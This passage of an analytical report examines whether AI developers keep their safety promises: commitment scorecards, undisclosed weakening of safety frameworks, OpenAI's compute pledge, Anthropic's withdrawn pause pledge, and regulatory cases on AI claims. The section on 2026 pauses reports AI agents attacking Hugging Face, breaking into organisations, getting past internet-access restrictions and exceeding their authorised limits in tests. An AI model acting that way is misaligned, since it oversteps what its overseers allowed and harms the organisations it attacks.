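| Give its trust and safety team real authority or resources | 2 (Google and Inflection) |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company kept the promise to describe its model's capabilities, which it would have wanted to do anyway to attract customers.

The weakest area was protecting model weights from theft, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9% in one place, but the individual scores it lists fit the lower figure.) The next weakest was rewarding outsiders who report faults, at 34%. This low score is more surprising, because a company that wants people to use its reward scheme has little reason to keep it secret.

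Like the grades in the AI Safety Index, these scores mostly measure disclosure. Most of the commitments didn't require a company to publish anything, so a zero doesn't prove that it broke one. The scoring also treats promises that don't apply to a company inconsistently. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-generated content of that kind, while companies that mostly don't build models could get zero for failing to protect their weights. This makes the lower half of the ranking hard to interpret.

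Some points were also easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Wang and colleagues gave Meta its point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one question out of 30, but both companies clearly gave the public more to check than most of the others did. The study has no scores from before the companies signed, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything.

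### Changes that a changelog leaves out

A developer can also avoid breaking difficult promises by rewriting them. Developers fairly often revise their safety frameworks, which are published rules on which risks call for which safeguards. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of this revision developers disclosed in their own announcements.

Zhu collected 43 versions of the frameworks of 12 developers. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered at least one of six things:

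- what the commitment covers
- the threshold that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is (a "must" that becomes a "may", for example)
- what the developer has to disclose
- what happens as a result

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Developers had published an account for eight of the pairs, and those eight contained 392 material changes.

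| What the developer's account told the reader | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment, or the type of commitment, and the direction of the change | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its type, but not the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about it | 118 | 30% |

Between 30% and 64% of the changes were undisclosed, depending on whether a vague mention counts as disclosure. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

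Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. On the stricter definition, developers made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

The 75% excludes 173 commitments that developers added. If each addition counts as a strengthening, slightly under half of all material changes were weakenings. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because one new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for the loss of a promise to stop training.

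Some of the examples are more persuasive than the totals. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024 rates. The next version dropped the number and replaced the dates with "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change.

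Anthropic does better than the others in one respect, because it published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its seven revisions. But it didn't publish one for its largest revision, in February 2026. The announcement of that revision omitted 27 of its 86 material changes and described another 31 only vaguely.

These figures depend on many judgments, which Zhu made and checked with help from Anthropic's Claude models. No other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their labels often differed from Zhu's on whether an announcement was clear or vague, although the overall rates moved by only a few points. Zhu also warns that silence about a change doesn't show an intention to conceal it, because the people who write a changelog may just describe the changes they care about.

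Even an innocent omission is a problem for auditors, because they usually check a company against its current rules. A company that drops a promise in March can pass an audit in April with no faults found.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work.

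This promise was unusually concrete, but it could be read in more than one way. "To date" means that the 20% applies to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 units four years later, the promise would cover 20 units, or 2% of the later total. A reader who remembered only "20%" would expect 200 units.

OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, saying it was integrating the team's work into its wider research. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that about six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received the share of computing power it was promised.

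In August 2024 Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company, and presented this as what it had said in July 2023. The new version does not base the 20% on the computing resources OpenAI had in 2023, so the amount could be much larger. But "safety efforts" covers far more than the control of superintelligence. It could include the filters that stop a chatbot from giving medical advice, which a company that sells chatbots needs anyway.

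OpenAI has a partial defence, because its original announcement called the new team its main bet but said it expected "many teams to contribute", so computing power used elsewhere could count towards the pledge. The four-year period also runs until July 2027. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike spoke under his own name and was in a position to know.

There is strong evidence that the team didn't get what most readers thought OpenAI had promised. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the literal promise, because it doesn't appear to have published figures that would settle the matter. It could do so by disclosing how much computing power it had secured by 5 July 2023, how much it has since used for aligning superintelligence, and what work it counts toward that total.

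OpenAI has also funded alignment research that it doesn't control. It gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent researchers. That is a lot of money for those researchers, but it is less than a thousandth of 1% of the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI planned to spend on infrastructure.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was potentially far more expensive. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause developing more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't keep up with the safety measures the policy required. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's work on the subject, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said the company was adopting it unilaterally. A year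 before the pledge disappeared, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed this commitment. The company now promises to delay development in two situations:

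- It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that its catastrophic risks are under control, and Anthropic can't yet match them.

Both situations will probably be rare. The first requires a clear lead in a close race, and the second requires every relevant competitor to be careful. With five competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five would meet it is only about 17%.

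#### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. It had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI safety. And a company acting alone might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards that Anthropic's most capable future models would need. It cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

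The policy adds that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is the "they will do it anyway" argument from Conitzer's game, and it can be sound. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it considered a version of the argument. A footnote to its first policy said that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

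#### Whether this was a broken promise

Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic and points out that the old policy already had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version widened it to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

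They also say the old pledge gave the company's staff a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to stop. A company that had promised less might report the danger more honestly. They think openly dropping a promise is better than keeping it on paper and then using the escape clause. They note that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards and that it added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

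However, they think that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding, and that dropping it makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

I think "withdrawn" describes the pledge better than "broken" or "kept". There is no public evidence that Anthropic ever reached the point where it had to pause and carried on anyway. It removed the promise before that point, when the people relying on it needed it to stay. A company can be expected to keep a revocable pledge only while pausing would cost it less than revoking the pledge. If revoking it would cost $1 billion in lost trust, the company can be expected to accept a pause that costs $500 million, but not one that costs $5 billion.

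The same reasoning applies to the new promises. Anthropic had already reached version 3.4 of the policy by July 2026, with the appendix on competitors still in its table of contents. Anthropic does publish a log of the changes, and in 2024 it used the log to admit that it hadn't fully followed its own rules, in ways few outsiders would have discovered. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area weren't designed to provide the required safety margin.

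### Pauses and a shelved release

In the summer and autumn of 2026, both companies did things that cost them time or sales.

| Action | Likely cost | Another reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks | Time | Its agents had just attacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Time, and a delay to its next models | The same attack |
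| Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Time | Its models had broken into three organisations |
| OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models in September | Time, and possibly some business | An agent had got past restrictions on internet access |
| OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Sales of a new flagship model | A model that exceeds its instructions could harm customers |

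OpenAI described its August delays in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Press Trust of India took its details of the September pause from OpenAI's report, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

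These actions are better evidence than a slogan, but even a cynical company would have worried about lawyers, customers and senators after its agents attacked another business. Suppose 95% of companies that are serious about safety would pause after such an attack, and 70% of other companies would too. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, so a reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the company was serious about safety would raise that to 58%.

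The shelved release is stronger evidence. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up a product it had planned to start selling within weeks. If 80% of serious companies and 30% of others would do that, the likelihood ratio is 2.7. Together, the two actions would raise a 50% probability that OpenAI is serious to 78%. That figure is somewhat too high, because OpenAI made both decisions under the same public pressure.

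A delay also has to be long enough to matter. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer that made no progress for two weeks would miss about 9% growth. OpenAI stopped only some of its training in August, so it probably lost less. Nobody outside the company has confirmed how much training stopped. An embedded evaluator could check this by comparing the company's records of chip use before and during a pause.

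The pauses should make readers somewhat more willing to believe OpenAI and Anthropic when they say they will delay a model that fails a test. This is one of the few kinds of safety statement for which both companies now have a record. Pausing was more responsible than continuing, but most of the pauses happened because safeguards had failed, so they aren't a reason to trust the companies' statements about how well their safeguards work.

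The written promises were also a poor guide to what developers did. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but by August it had paused some of its training. It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company is.

### Claims that regulators have examined

Legal cases about AI claims differ in how much they establish. An inquiry means only that an authority is asking questions. A complaint states what the authority believes happened. A settlement ends the case, usually without the company admitting wrongdoing. A finding after a contested hearing is stronger evidence, because the decision-maker has heard both sides. The California ruling on Tesla's product names followed such a hearing, but the cases below were not decided that way.

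#### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It said its scanners used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless items such as keys and phones, and that this made them more accurate, faster and cheaper to run than metal detectors.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive business practices, filed a complaint against the company, alleging that its scanners had missed some weapons and set off alarms for ordinary school items such as laptops and binders. In one case, a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner and a stabbing followed. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and according to the FTC the false alarm rate rose to 50%, which would mean about 500 unnecessary searches every morning in a school of 1,000 pupils.

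Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order bars it from making unsupported claims about how well its scanners detect weapons or ignore harmless items, and about how they compare with metal detectors. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel their contracts. It paid no fine, and no court decided whether the FTC's allegations were true.

This is the closest legal parallel to a claim that a method is both the fastest and the safest. A scanner can keep the queue moving by never sounding an alarm, or catch every knife by sounding one for everybody, but it is hard to do both at the same setting. A developer has the same problem if it shows that its AI is fast in one configuration and safe in another, for example if a model scores well on capability with its filters off and well on safety with them on.

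#### Delphia's missing algorithm

Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, told the public that it used AI to learn from its clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity. It said this helped predict which companies were about to succeed.

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, issued an order finding that from 2019 to 2023 Delphia had claimed AI capabilities it did not have. According to the order, the company admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had never built an algorithm to use clients' data as it had claimed, but it kept making false claims. Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings, and did not contest them at a hearing.

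Delphia's clients would have found it very hard to tell whether AI was behind their investments, because they saw only whether an investment went up or down, and it could do either with or without AI. The examiners found out by asking the company for details that its clients had no right to demand. An investor in a secretive AI laboratory has more bargaining power than Delphia's clients had, but the public does not.

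#### California's ban on false safety statements

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has similarly prohibited developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

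The law also requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that a justification explains why a framework changed but needn't list what changed. In Zhu's data, silence about what changed was no less common in revisions published after the law took effect, but this is weak evidence because there were only three revisions before it and five after.

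The first public accusation came within weeks, in February 2026. A private watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking ability as a precaution, and the group said the company's own framework therefore required safeguards that OpenAI hadn't applied. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The attorney general doesn't appear to have taken any public enforcement action under the ban.

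The dispute shows how hard such a law is to enforce when the developer writes the rules, especially if those rules are vague. A company can defend its reading of an ambiguous framework as reasonable, and the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

The law's penalties also don't cover most of the developers that make the boldest claims. They apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. iQ Company is far below both thresholds, and Safe Superintelligence Inc. has no products to earn revenue from.

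#### The FTC's inquiry into AI laboratories

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had been going on for weeks. The FTC hasn't publicly accused any of them of wrongdoing in this inquiry, so the inquiry isn't evidence that any of their claims are false. It could eventually produce some of the best evidence available, because the FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents and voluntary reviewers such as METR can't.

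#### Why "safest" is hard to challenge

American courts generally don't treat vague boasts, which lawyers call "puffery", as deceptive, on the theory that no sensible customer relies on a café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world. To be deceptive, a claim has to be specific enough to be false. The FTC could challenge Evolv because people can check whether a scanner detects a knife, and the SEC could challenge Delphia because it could ask to see the algorithm.

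A lawyer could defend "the safest path to superintelligence" as both a boast and a forecast, because it is a superlative about something that doesn't exist yet. A claim that a named safeguard stops 99% of attacks is far easier to challenge in court. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer the grander claim, which is a reason to give it less weight. If no regulator has objected to such a claim, that is very weak evidence that it is true.

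### Recurring forms of overstatement

The cases suggest several patterns to look for in a new claim:

- **Describing a capability that doesn't exist.** The SEC found that Delphia had never built the algorithm it advertised. The case ended in a settlement.
- **Promising two benefits that pull against each other.** The FTC alleged that Evolv's scanners couldn't reliably find weapons and ignore harmless items at the same time. This case was also settled.
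- **Choosing a name that promises more than the product does.** A California judge found this of Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" after a hearing.
- **Giving a percentage without a clear total.** OpenAI's 20% could mean a fifth of its computing power or, a few years later, a fiftieth.
- **Presenting a policy that the company can change as a commitment that binds it.** Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted 29 months.
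- **Announcing improvements and leaving out what got weaker.** Google DeepMind said that it had "sharpened" its thresholds in a revision that removed a number from one of them.
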